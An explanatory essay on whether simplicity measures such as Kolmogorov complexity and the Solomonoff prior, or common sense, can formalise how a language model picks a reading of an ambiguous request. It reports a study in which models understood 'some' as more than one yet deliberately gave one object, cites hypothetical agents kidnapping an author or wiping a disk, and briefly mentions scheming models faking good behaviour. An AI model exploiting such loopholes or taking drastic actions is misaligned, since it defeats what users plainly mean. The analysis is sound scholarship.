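# Can simplicity or common sense be formalised for interpreting instructions to a language model?

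## What an ambiguous request asks of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and most people encounter one as an assistant that takes requests in ordinary English. Almost any request has several possible interpretations, or *readings*, and speakers rarely spell out which one they mean. Human listeners usually choose the right one without noticing that there was a choice.

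Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have tried for decades to specify how a listener should choose between readings of an ambiguous request. Two recurring suggestions are to take the simplest reading or to take the one that common sense supports. Formalising either suggestion means replacing it with a definition that gives each reading a number, so that two people who apply the definition to the same request get the same answer.

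### Three requests

In the forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, someone says "Tell me a story" to a hypothetical, much more capable version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri could copy a story from the internet, or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. Most people would add that Siri should make up a new story. A parent who says the same words to a child with torn trousers wants an account of what happened.

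"Get me a coffee" looks more definite. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* that a friend will pour a cup from the pot or buy one from a shop, and won't come back with a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it act in the world, might buy a coffee plantation or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. Friends also make mistakes, but smaller ones, such as bringing a hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced.

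The oldest of the three examples is from *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks, "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" and is told yes. The questioner looks, finds none, and learns that the water is in the cells of an eggplant. The question could be about something to drink, any moisture at all, or a leak. Winograd and Flores held that a serious question comes out of a background of purposes, and that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to that background (quoted in Wikiquote, *Terry Winograd*).

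The examples of the eggplant and the kidnapped author show different failures. The eggplant answer rests on a mistake about what the questioner wants to find out. The kidnapper delivers the story the speaker wanted, but by means the speaker would have ruled out had they thought of them. Schneier and Raghavan distinguish these failures, naming one after Dionysus, who gave King Midas his golden touch, and the other after the golem, which went to unreasonable lengths to guard its community. A single framework can cover both if a reading of a request includes the unspoken limits on how to fulfil it. "A story, by any means" and "a story, without hurting anyone" are then separate readings of the same four words.

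### From predicting text to weighing readings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

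P(continuation | text so far) = P(token 1 | text so far) × P(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. Given the prompt "Tell me a story", it continues the kind of document in which those words are likely to appear, so the next words may well be "said the little girl, climbing into bed". An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that its developers have trained further to carry out requests, typically using examples of good responses and people's judgments of which of two responses is better. It still produces probabilities over tokens, but the extra training has made continuations that answer the user more probable.

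Neither model needs to contain a list of readings for its probabilities to imply a weighting of them. Suppose an instruction-tuned model is told that a refrigerator contains half an eggplant and a jar of mustard, and must answer in one word whether there is any water in it. "No" is right if the questioner is thirsty, and "Yes" is right if any moisture counts. A model that gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1 has in effect weighted the first reading nine to one over the second.

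For longer answers, the weight that the model's behaviour gives to a reading is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that would satisfy that reading. These weights needn't add up to one, because some responses satisfy several readings and others, such as a clarifying question, satisfy none.

The weights also depend on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, nine-to-one odds become certainty. Lowering a common setting called temperature has a similar but smaller effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 0.9 becomes about 0.99. The weights therefore describe what a system does with a request, but they are weaker evidence of how sure it is about the speaker's meaning.

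### Bayes' rule for readings

How ought the weights to come out? The standard answer in probability theory is Bayes' rule, which for readings takes this form:

P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading, context) × P(reading | context)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the reading before anyone considers the exact wording. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that a speaker who meant that reading would have used these words in this context. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the reading after combining the two. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each reading, then dividing by the total, gives posteriors that add up to one.

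The table applies the rule to the water question in two places, a home kitchen and a biochemistry laboratory. All the priors and likelihoods are invented for illustration. For simplicity, the likelihoods are the same in both places, although in reality they would differ too.

| Reading | Likelihood | Prior, kitchen | Posterior, kitchen | Prior, laboratory | Posterior, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
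| Something to drink | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.05 | 0.108 |
| A leak or puddle | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.032 |
| Any moisture at all | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.860 |

For the first row in the kitchen, 0.20 × 0.90 is 0.18. The other two products are 0.0018 and 0.001, so the total is 0.1828. Dividing 0.18 by 0.1828 gives 0.985.

Comparing the kitchen and laboratory rows shows that the interpretation depends mostly on the prior. The wording favours drink over moisture by only two to one. In the kitchen, the prior favours drink by ninety to one, so the combined odds are 180 to one for drink. In the laboratory, the prior favours moisture by sixteen to one, so the same words give odds of eight to one for moisture. Bayes' rule does not explain where these priors come from.

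Some critics think the problem starts earlier, with listing the possible readings. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, discusses the refrigerator exchange in Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*. In a laboratory, he says, the eggplant answer might be a helpful warning to someone about to store a reagent that water spoils. For two people lost in the desert who find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator, "in the cells of the eggplant" would be wonderful news. He argues that nobody could list in advance all the circumstances that might matter, and that people mostly hear one meaning without sorting through alternatives. He concludes that there is no algorithm or general method for interpretation.

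John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was less pessimistic about the same example. In *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), a short reply to the book, he admitted that some of its cases were a problem for existing formal systems. He thought that treating them properly would take a considerable elaboration of non-monotonic reasoning, a kind of logic in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts as well.

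Chapman is right that no finite table covers every case. His stronger conclusion is harder to defend now, because a language model is an algorithm that works without a list of readings and can tell a thirsty person from a chemist when the context makes the difference clear. Part of his objection still holds, because nobody can read a general method off the model's parameters, and a formalisation is supposed to provide a method that people can state and check.

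### Understanding a request and following it

A listener can understand what a speaker meant and still not do it. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian, Parece and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from revolutionary Russia. In 1917, officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block a march of mill-workers. The riders lined up their horses as a barricade, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath. The paper's studies of everyday life suggest that the cavalry's behaviour was quite typical. People use loopholes mostly with equals and superiors, and they expect others to use them when the two sides want different things and open refusal would have bad consequences.

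Ullman and Bridgers (2024), in *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, describe the genie of folklore as exploiting an ambiguous request to misunderstand its goal on purpose. In one of their examples, a landlord asks a tenant for "some weeding", and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. Adding caveats doesn't help with such a listener, who can misread those too. They contrast the genie with a machine that optimises a formula its engineers wrote. The engineers can see the goal behind the formula, but the machine doesn't try to infer it. A better prior over readings might help with the machine, but it wouldn't help with the genie, who already has the right reading.

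Language models can behave like the tenant. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models answered "more than one" every time, and the other three were all small. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the eleven, yet it gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials. It and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one even when they had 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen 2.5 models generally gave more than one.

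A second experiment used a card game whose scoring rules had the form "A and B or C", which a reader can bracket in two ways. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always bracketed the same way would average 50 on a scale where 100 means taking the better payoff every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the commercial models, above 50 but far short of 100, so grammar alone can't explain its readings.

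These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experimenters also told the models to hoard, so the models were trading one instruction off against another. Still, the models' behaviour differed greatly from their multiple-choice answers, which limits what anyone can learn by watching a model act. For example, someone who saw only the single ring would conclude that Llama took "some" to mean one.

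### What a principled prior has to do

If an assistant intends to cooperate, the open question is where its prior comes from. A principled prior has to meet three requirements.

A formal definition of simplicity or common sense must not depend on the designer's hunch about each case. The numbers in the table fail this test completely. A designer who gives kidnapping a prior of one in a billion because kidnapping is absurd has recorded a piece of common sense without explaining it, and will have to make another judgement for the coffee plantation.

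A program must also be able to compute the prior, or at least approximate it well enough to rank the readings that matter. A definition that would take unlimited time to evaluate may settle a philosophical argument, but an assistant can't use it to choose a reading.

Finally, the prior must favour what speakers mean. A rule can be impartial and easy to compute and still give bad answers. One such rule treats all readings as equally probable beforehand. In the kitchen example, with the same likelihoods, it gives drink a posterior of about 0.63 and moisture about 0.31, which is far too high for the eggplant reading. If the moisture reading is then split into "moisture in the air" and "moisture in the food", each with the old likelihood of 0.10, drink drops to about 0.48, although nothing about the kitchen or the question has changed. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because they depend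 on how somebody divided up the list of readings.

Simplicity is attractive as a source of the prior partly because it seems to need no such list. Each reading is weighted by the length of its description, with shorter ones counting for more. The forum post about Siri takes this approach, arguing that instructions for copying a story are much shorter than instructions for kidnapping an author. It also concedes that this claim tends to fail on close inspection, since the length depends on the language Siri is instructed in.

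## Measuring simplicity by the length of a description

Weighting readings by the length of their descriptions requires a rule for what counts as a description. Ordinary English is too loose to provide one. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, consider "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". This phrase has thirteen words, so any number that fitted it would contradict it by having a description of less than twenty words. They avoid this problem by accepting only descriptions that a computer can carry out, which in practice means programs.

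### Programs as descriptions

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in a stated language. *Kolmogorov complexity* is description length in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. For a string of characters x, the definition is

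K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) such that U(p) = x

Here U is the language, p is a program, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. U(p) = x means that p prints x and then stops.

Ten thousand ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them and the number 10,000 takes only 14 bits to write. A short program also produces the digits of π, even though they look patternless. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

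All these lengths depend on the language, which we can hold fixed for now. A reading or a plan also has a Kolmogorov complexity once someone writes it down as a string.

### Turning lengths into probabilities

Description lengths can be converted into probabilities for use in Bayes' rule by giving a description of n bits a probability of 2 to the power of minus n. This is the chance that n flips of a fair coin spell out that description, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Suppose a code gives four readings of an instruction the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. If someone flips the coin until the results spell a codeword, the four readings come up with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one.

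The trick works only if no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the flips never spell two at once. In such a code, called *prefix-free*, the codewords' probabilities add up to at most one. The definition of Kolmogorov complexity normally requires programs to be prefix-free too. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the resulting weights, 2^−K(x), "a rigorous form of Occam's razor", the maxim that the simplest explanation is best.

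In the other direction, a probability P converts to a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. In the kitchen example, before rounding, the prior of 0.90 for something to drink converts to 0.15 bits and the prior of 0.01 for moisture to 6.64. Their likelihoods of 0.20 and 0.10 convert to 2.32 and 3.32 bits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits, so the total is 2.47 bits for drink and 9.97 for moisture. The difference of about 7.5 bits gives odds of 180 to one in favour of drink, the same as before.

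Choosing the reading with the smallest total is an instance of the *minimum description length principle*, a statistical method that Jorma Rissanen began developing in 1978. It picks the theory that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the theory and to state the data with the theory's help. Here the reading is the theory and the speaker's words are the data.

The conversion works for every prior, so it can't justify any of them. For example, it just turns the designer's one-in-a-billion guess about kidnapping into a thirty-bit codeword. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to avoid such guesses by using a single general-purpose language, fixed before anyone looks at the readings.

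### The Solomonoff prior

Many different programs can print the same string. The *Solomonoff prior* counts all of them:

m(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p with U(p) = x

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, interpret m(x) as the chance that a computer prints x when its program consists of coin flips. Their example is a string of one hundred ones. If coin flips produced the string directly, its chance would be 2^−100, or about 10^−30, the same as for any other string of that length. Running the flips as a program makes the string far more likely, because a short program that prints it has a reasonable chance of coming up. The prior combines Occam's preference for simple hypotheses with a principle they attribute to Epicurus, that of keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations.

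Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that −log₂ m(x) equals K(x), give or take a constant that doesn't depend on x, so the shortest program alone determines the prior to within a constant factor. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that this was not obvious in advance. The prior counts every program, and a string with 1,024 programs of thirty bits each gets as much weight from them as it would from a single program of twenty bits.

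Solomonoff wanted the prior for prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of zeros. One hypothesis is that the zeros go on for ever, and another is that ten zeros give way to ones. Python programs for the two, the second slightly shorter than Neth's own, might be:

```
while True: print(0)
```

```
for i in range(10): print(0)
while True: print(1)
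```

The first program has 20 characters and the second has 49. Python code is not compact, so suppose that the programs take 12 and 20 bits in a more compact language. After ten zeros, both hypotheses fit the observations perfectly. Their weights are 2^−12 and 2^−20, which gives odds of 256 to one that the zeros continue. If these were the only candidates, the next digit would be zero with probability 0.996. The full calculation sums the weights of all programs whose output begins with ten zeros, excluding any that is just another program in the sum with extra bits added to the end.

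The weights add up to less than one, because some programs run for ever without printing anything more and their share of the probability is lost. Neth describes a way of rescaling the weights to correct this small defect.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest length

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof in Grünwald and Vitányi starts by supposing that such a program exists. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a string must exist because only finitely many programs are shorter than that.

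The second program consists of the calculator, a loop and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write in a simple prefix-free code. If the calculator and the loop took 50,000 bits, the whole program would take about 50,040. Yet it would print a string that, by the calculator's result, no program under a million bits can print. A longer calculator would lead to the same contradiction with a higher threshold, and raising the threshold from a million to a billion adds only about 20 bits, so the calculator can't exist.

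A search for the shortest program that prints a string can run many programs side by side and record the shortest one that has succeeded so far. Running them one at a time, starting with the shortest, can fail because some programs never stop, and no general test can tell them from programs that are merely slow. The side-by-side search will eventually find the shortest program, but in general nobody can tell when it has.

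In practice, a file compressor such as gzip gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. Upper limits are not enough to rank readings. If the shortest known description is 400 bits for one plan and 3,000 bits for another, the second plan may still have an undiscovered description of 300 bits.

A sufficiently restricted language solves this, because a program can then check every description in it. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the resulting measure depends on the class of descriptions and "can make no claims to objectivity or absoluteness". The measure gives an assistant a usable prior, but that prior depends on the restrictions someone chose.

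### The argument about Siri

The forum post about Siri applies these ideas to requests. It treats a trained assistant as a function, which takes in a request and returns an action. Its argument has five steps:

1. The training data pair requests with good actions but don't include "Tell me a story". A function that responds by copying a story and one that responds by kidnapping an author can therefore both match every example.
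2. When many functions match the examples, training strongly favours simple ones, in the sense of low Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Explicit instructions for copying a story take many fewer characters than explicit instructions for kidnapping an author.
4. The function that copies is therefore simpler than the function that kidnaps.
5. Training will therefore tend to produce an assistant that copies.

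The claim about training is an empirical one about neural networks, and the post's author offers the prediction as plausible without trying to justify it. The fourth step, which the post leaves unstated, is a separate problem. A function covers every possible request, while the instructions cover only one, so comparing the two sets of instructions doesn't show which function has the shorter description. The rule "Do whatever will get the highest rating from the user" is short and determines what to do about stories, and it could lead to a kidnapping without mentioning authors. A function that copies stories but writes original birthday messages may need a longer rule.

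Besides the measure's dependence on Siri's language, the author doubted it because the instruction "tell me a story" has the same length whichever of the two actions it leads to.

To fix this, the post suggests measuring the length of the message Siri would have to send to its sub-agents, such as kidnapping drones. This helps if the sub-agents are simple machines that need every movement spelled out, because a kidnapping takes many movements. It helps much less if they are capable. A drone that can already abduct people needs little more than a name, and a sub-agent as clever as Siri could be sent the original four words. The measure also penalises harmless physical work, since fetching a cup of coffee would take a longer message than deleting all of someone's files.

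Another difficulty, which a commenter raised, is that an agent that does a task can be simple to build even when its behaviour is complicated to explain. The post's author replied that a short, precise description of such an agent is already a short program for the task, so the longer explanation is a less efficient description of the same solution.

The reply is correct about Kolmogorov complexity, but it undermines the claim that kidnapping takes longer to describe, because a short program for an agent is also a short description of whatever the agent ends up doing. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) contains a theorem that the best sequence of t actions in an environment is no more complex than the number t, up to a constant, if the description of the environment is given and not counted. A program can find that sequence by searching, so "the best t actions here" is enough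 to specify it, even if it looks intricate. If kidnapping an author were the best way to score well, the kidnapping would be simple in this sense.

The same paper notes that the theorem fails for measures that also count the search's running time, such as one that Levin proposed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) offers a similar hypothesis about training. It suggests that a search for the shortest program that solves a task is more likely to find a program that itself searches for good actions, and that penalising running time would make this less likely. The paper adds that the effect is less clear for realistic training methods.

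*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* takes the worry much further. It argues that very short programs can specify whole universes, and that some of those universes will contain agents who try to influence anyone predicting with the Solomonoff prior. This argument concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, so it has little direct bearing on an assistant choosing a story. But like the commenter's objection, it depends on the fact that a short program can have very complicated consequences.

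### Deciding what to describe

Neth mentions in passing that a real problem has to be encoded as a binary string before the Solomonoff prior can apply to it, and that there are many ways to do this. With a request, it is also unclear whether to encode its words, the plan for carrying it out, the goal of that plan, or the state of the world afterwards.

The table gives lengths in bits for four responses to "Tell me a story". The first column of figures gives the length of the request, which is 15 characters at eight bits each. The other figures are invented for illustration.

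| Response | Words of the request | Plan | Goal | List of changes to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a story | 120 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a new story | 120 | 8,000 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Print the word "story" | 120 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Coerce an author | 120 | 3,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

Measuring the request leaves all four responses tied, as the post's author feared. Measuring plans ranks printing the word first, then copying, coercion and writing a new story. Measuring goals ranks copying, coercion and writing a new story equally, ahead of printing the word. Measuring changes to the world ranks printing the word first, then copying, writing a new story and coercion. None of these measures ranks writing a new story alone in first place, although most people would want that response.

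The plan lengths are for an assistant that has commands for printing text, fetching web pages and directing robots, but none for composing fiction. A plan to write a new story therefore has to contain the story itself, which takes roughly 8,000 bits for a thousand words after compression. Adding a command that calls a language model might cut the plan to 100 bits, making it shorter than the plan for copying.

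An agent has reasons to prefer short plans. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) aims to make complicated environments more manageable for robots and other machines by finding low-complexity policies, or rules for choosing actions. Such policies may make the agent's job easier, but that is not evidence that the user had the shortest plan in mind.

Goals have a different weakness. Copying, writing and coercion tie because all three serve the goal "the user has a story". The goal can separate them only if it includes a limit, such as "without hurting anyone", which lengthens the description. If the limit adds twenty bits, the reading that includes it is about a million times less probable under the prior than the one without it. A preference for short goals therefore works against the unspoken limits that a cooperative listener is supposed to respect.

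A goal with a short description can also require a complex model to pursue it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, distinguishes the simplicity of a goal from the simplicity of the parameters that implement the whole model. A model with a simple goal may need extra parameters to work out how its present behaviour serves that goal.

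The list of changes is the only measure of the four that puts coercion last on its own, since a kidnapping changes many things that copying a file does not. But a list of changes is not the shortest possible description. Grünwald and Vitányi define *conditional* complexity, K(y|x), as the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. If x is a long random number and y is three times x, then K(y|x) is tiny, even though the digits of y look nothing like those of x.

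The same can happen with the world before and after a request. If events follow short, predictable laws, a program given the world beforehand can simulate the plan and print the result, so describing the result takes only slightly more bits than describing the plan. The description of coercion then shrinks from 20,000 bits to around 3,000, and is again shorter than that of writing a new story. Some drastic changes have short descriptions even when written as lists. For example, if someone asks an assistant to free up disk space, the easiest result to describe is an empty disk.

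The shortest plan in the table is to print the word "story", which is useless to anyone who wants a story, and doing nothing would be shorter still. Bayes' rule counts against printing the word, because someone who wanted to see it on a screen would hardly say "Tell me a story". Suppose such a speaker is a million times less likely to say those words than one who would be happy with a copied story. That adds a penalty of about 20 bits, but the plan to print the word is 350 bits shorter than the plan to copy a story, so it still scores better by 330 bits.

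Defenders of the forum post can answer that it uses simplicity only to choose between functions that already match the training examples. If the examples include jokes and poems, a function that replies to requests by printing a single noun will probably not match them. This is a good answer to the single-word story, but it means that the examples rule out the useless response, and simplicity is only used to choose among the functions that remain.

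Programmers have tried using brevity as a tie-breaker in *programming by example*, where a user supplies a few inputs with the desired outputs and a system looks for a program that fits. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) reports that most such systems for transforming text rank the candidates by heuristics or past data, in ways meant to favour short and simple programs, and that with too few examples the top-ranked program may not be the one the user intended. Suppose a user who wants first-name initials shows that "Maria Lopez" should become "M". "Take the first character" fits this example and is shorter than "take the initial of the first name", but it would turn "Dr Ana Ruiz" into "D" instead of "A".

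*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating programs, describes systems that deal with this by looking for an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and asking the user what the output should be. For the list of names, such a system would ask about "Dr Ana Ruiz" before processing the rest.

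## Why the shortest description depends on the language chosen

In English, "take the first character" is a shorter rule than "take the initial of the first name". But someone who cleans up mailing lists all day might prefer a language with a two-letter command for the initial of a first name and no command for picking out a character by its position. In that language, the initial rule, which is the one the user wanted, is shorter, because taking the first character requires a small program.

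Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the language chosen, because someone has to pick one of infinitely many universal programming languages as the *reference language*. A theorem limits how much this choice can change the length of an object's shortest description. The limit is small enough to ignore for very long objects, but not for the readings of a short request.

### The invariance theorem

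For any two universal languages A and B, there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in A, and K_B(x) is the same for B. The number c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof uses an *interpreter*, a program in one language that carries out programs in another:

1. A can express any computation, so it can express an interpreter for B. Call the interpreter's length c₁.
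2. Take the shortest program for x in B, which has K_B(x) bits, and put the interpreter in front of it.
3. The result is a program in A that prints x, and it has c₁ + K_B(x) bits.
4. The shortest program for x in A can't be longer than this one, so K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c₁.

An interpreter for A written in B, with length c₂, gives the same inequality with A and B swapped. Setting c to the larger of c₁ and c₂ completes the proof.

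Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, construct a language whose shortest descriptions are at most a constant longer than those in any given language. They number all possible languages. A program in the new language consists of n zeros, a one, and then a program in language number n. A program from language number 7 therefore grows by 8 bits, and one from language number 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 bits. Writing the number more compactly cuts the second increase to 41 bits, but the lengths still depend on the order in which the languages are numbered.

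They note that Solomonoff gave the proof as an informal argument in 1964. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he had already presented the basic ideas in a November 1960 report, and Marvin Minsky described his findings, including this theorem, in April 1961.

### Opposite preferences within the limit

Suppose "Get me a coffee" could mean a cup of coffee or a coffee plantation, and that an interpreter for either of two languages, A and B, takes 100 bits to write in the other. The lengths below are invented.

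| Language | A cup of coffee | A coffee plantation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| B | 45 bits | 5 bits |

The shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by 5 bits for the cup and 55 for the plantation, which is consistent with the theorem. But the cup is about a million times more probable than the plantation under A, and about a trillion times less probable under B. B could be the in-house language of a commodities firm, with a short command for buying farmland.

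Changing the language can lengthen the shorter description by up to 100 bits and shorten the longer one by up to 100. The theorem therefore guarantees that their order stays the same only if the gap between them is more than 200 bits.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008) note in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that, for any two strings, one can construct a universal machine that reverses which is more complex. They add that the constant bounding the difference in complexity between machines causes the most trouble with short strings, where it may exceed the strings' lengths.

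In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, the physicist Markus Müller shows how easy it is to define a universal computer that favours an arbitrary string. He starts with an ordinary universal computer, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. On U_nice, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second computer, U_bad, on which the one-bit program 0 prints s, and any program that begins with 1 runs the rest of itself on U_nice. U_bad can still compute everything that U_nice can, using programs one bit longer, but s now has a probability of more than one half. The same construction could make kidnapping an author the simplest response to "Tell me a story".

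### Green, grue and ten zeros

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty about words in 1955. In his example, an emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The next one observed will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all are grue.

Grue seems more complicated because its definition mentions observation. Goodman answered that this depends on the words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed", which is just as awkward.

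Neth applies the argument to programs. Take the two Python programs from the earlier example, one for endless zeros and one for ten zeros followed by ones, and replace the print command with an invented one, prinx. It prints the digit it is given for its first ten uses and the opposite digit after that. The two programs become:

```
while True: prinx(0)
```

```
for i in range(10): prinx(0)
while True: prinx(1)
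```

The 20-character program now prints ten zeros followed by ones, and the 49-character program prints zeros for ever. With the same illustrative lengths of 12 and 20 bits as before, the odds that a one follows ten zeros are 256 to one. Neth calls machines like this "gruesome" and ordinary ones "natural". He argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to expect another zero.

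This problem also applies to the forum post's argument about Siri. Suppose the examples contain a thousand requests for stories, and the assistant wrote a story each time. The rule "write a story" fits all of them, but so does "write a story for the first thousand requests, then coerce an author", which is shorter in some universal languages. Saul Kripke used a similar case to question whether past behaviour can ever determine which rule someone is following.

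### Whether any language is privileged

Muhlstein (2020) generalises these examples in *The Relativity of Induction*, arguing that the relative probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses under the Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the description language. He proves this by noting that any computable way of matching descriptions to hypotheses counts as a language, so we can rearrange a finite part of the matching at will.

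The four responses to "Tell me a story" show how. Take an ordinary language, put a 1 in front of all its programs, and use the codewords that begin with 0 for the four responses:

| Codeword | Response | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Coerce an author | 1/4 |
| 010 | Print the word "story" | 1/8 |
| 0110 | Copy a story | 1/16 |
| 01110 | Write a new story | 1/32 |

Longer programs that produce the same responses add almost nothing to these weights. The language is still universal, and shuffling the codewords can produce any of the 24 possible orders.

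Muhlstein extends the result to hypotheses that fit a given body of data. For any finite data and any ordering of these hypotheses, some language ranks them in that order. Someone who chooses the language after seeing the data can therefore get any prediction they like. This is consistent with learning from data in a language fixed beforehand.

Muhlstein makes the stronger claim that no language is fundamentally simpler than any other, and argues for it by symmetry. If a language D is the default, every other language needs an interpreter, which takes extra bits, so D is the simplest. The same reasoning would make any other language the simplest if it were the default.

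The argument shows that we can't prove a language superior by measuring overheads in that language, because every language has the lowest overhead when measured in itself. But the overheads between two languages can be unequal. U_bad needs one bit to run programs written for U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to run programs written for U_bad, because it has to be given the string s. The symmetry proof doesn't account for this difference. Muhlstein acknowledges that some of his results are rather informal, and this one leaves open whether comparing overheads across all languages could single one out.

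### Looking for the most central computer

Müller's paper attempts such a comparison. It starts from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate and uses a random walk to turn that idea into a set of weights.

A computer that has read the first bit of its input responds in some definite way to the rest, and Müller counts it as another computer. After reading a 1, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice. The walk starts at any universal computer and moves by reading bits. If both 0 and 1 lead to a universal computer, a coin flip decides between them. If only one does, the walk goes there. The walk always gets from U_bad to U_nice in one step, but getting back takes a specific sequence of about a million coin flips.

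If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares would form a *stationary distribution*. Müller could then have used them as weights to average the probability of a string over all universal computers, and the result would not have depended on any particular machine.

He proves that no such distribution exists, by constructing an endless chain of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, and M₃ reads three. If all the bits a computer reads are zeros, the walk leaves the chain for an ordinary computer. Otherwise it moves to the next computer in the chain. The chance of staying in the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and the product of these chances never falls below 0.2887. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning to M₁, so there is no set of computers in which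 the walk spends a fixed share of its time.

Some restricted families of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a particular string of bits resets every computer in the family to the same starting machine. Somebody has to choose the string and the machine, and that choice brings back the arbitrariness the method was supposed to remove.

Müller also shows that no restricted family can be the uniquely natural one. If a family works, applying the same computable reshuffling to the outputs of all its computers produces another that works equally well, with each string's probability moved to the string that replaces it. He interprets this as renaming the things that the strings describe. For a request, it could mean swapping the string that stands for copying a story with the string that stands for coercing an author. The mathematics of the strings doesn't show which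 is which. He concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too.

That broader conclusion is an argument rather than a theorem. It applies to methods that treat all computable renamings alike, and someone could reject that condition by using facts from outside mathematics. Özkural (2015) does this with physics in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposing the universe itself as the reference machine and defining a message's complexity as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. Shuffling the names of programs would then require a larger device, because storing the shuffled list takes extra material.

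The proposal gives a reason to exclude U_bad, which would need room for a million random bits. But Özkural also lists six alternatives to volume, based on energy or energy multiplied by time, and these could rank devices differently. Even an agreed physical measure would have little connection with what people mean when they ask for coffee.

### How far reasonable languages differ

Perhaps nobody would use U_bad or prinx, and the languages people do use are similar enough that the constant does not matter. Kolmogorov expected something like this. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965) presented an algorithmic definition of information alongside two older ones. In comments that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant without being openly arbitrary, but supposed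 that "reasonable" choices would give estimates differing by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same under any reasonable choice.

The novel has roughly three million characters, so at two bits per character it compresses to about six million bits. A difference of 300 bits is 0.005 per cent of that. The request "Tell me a story" is 120 bits long before compression, so the same difference would be more than twice its length.

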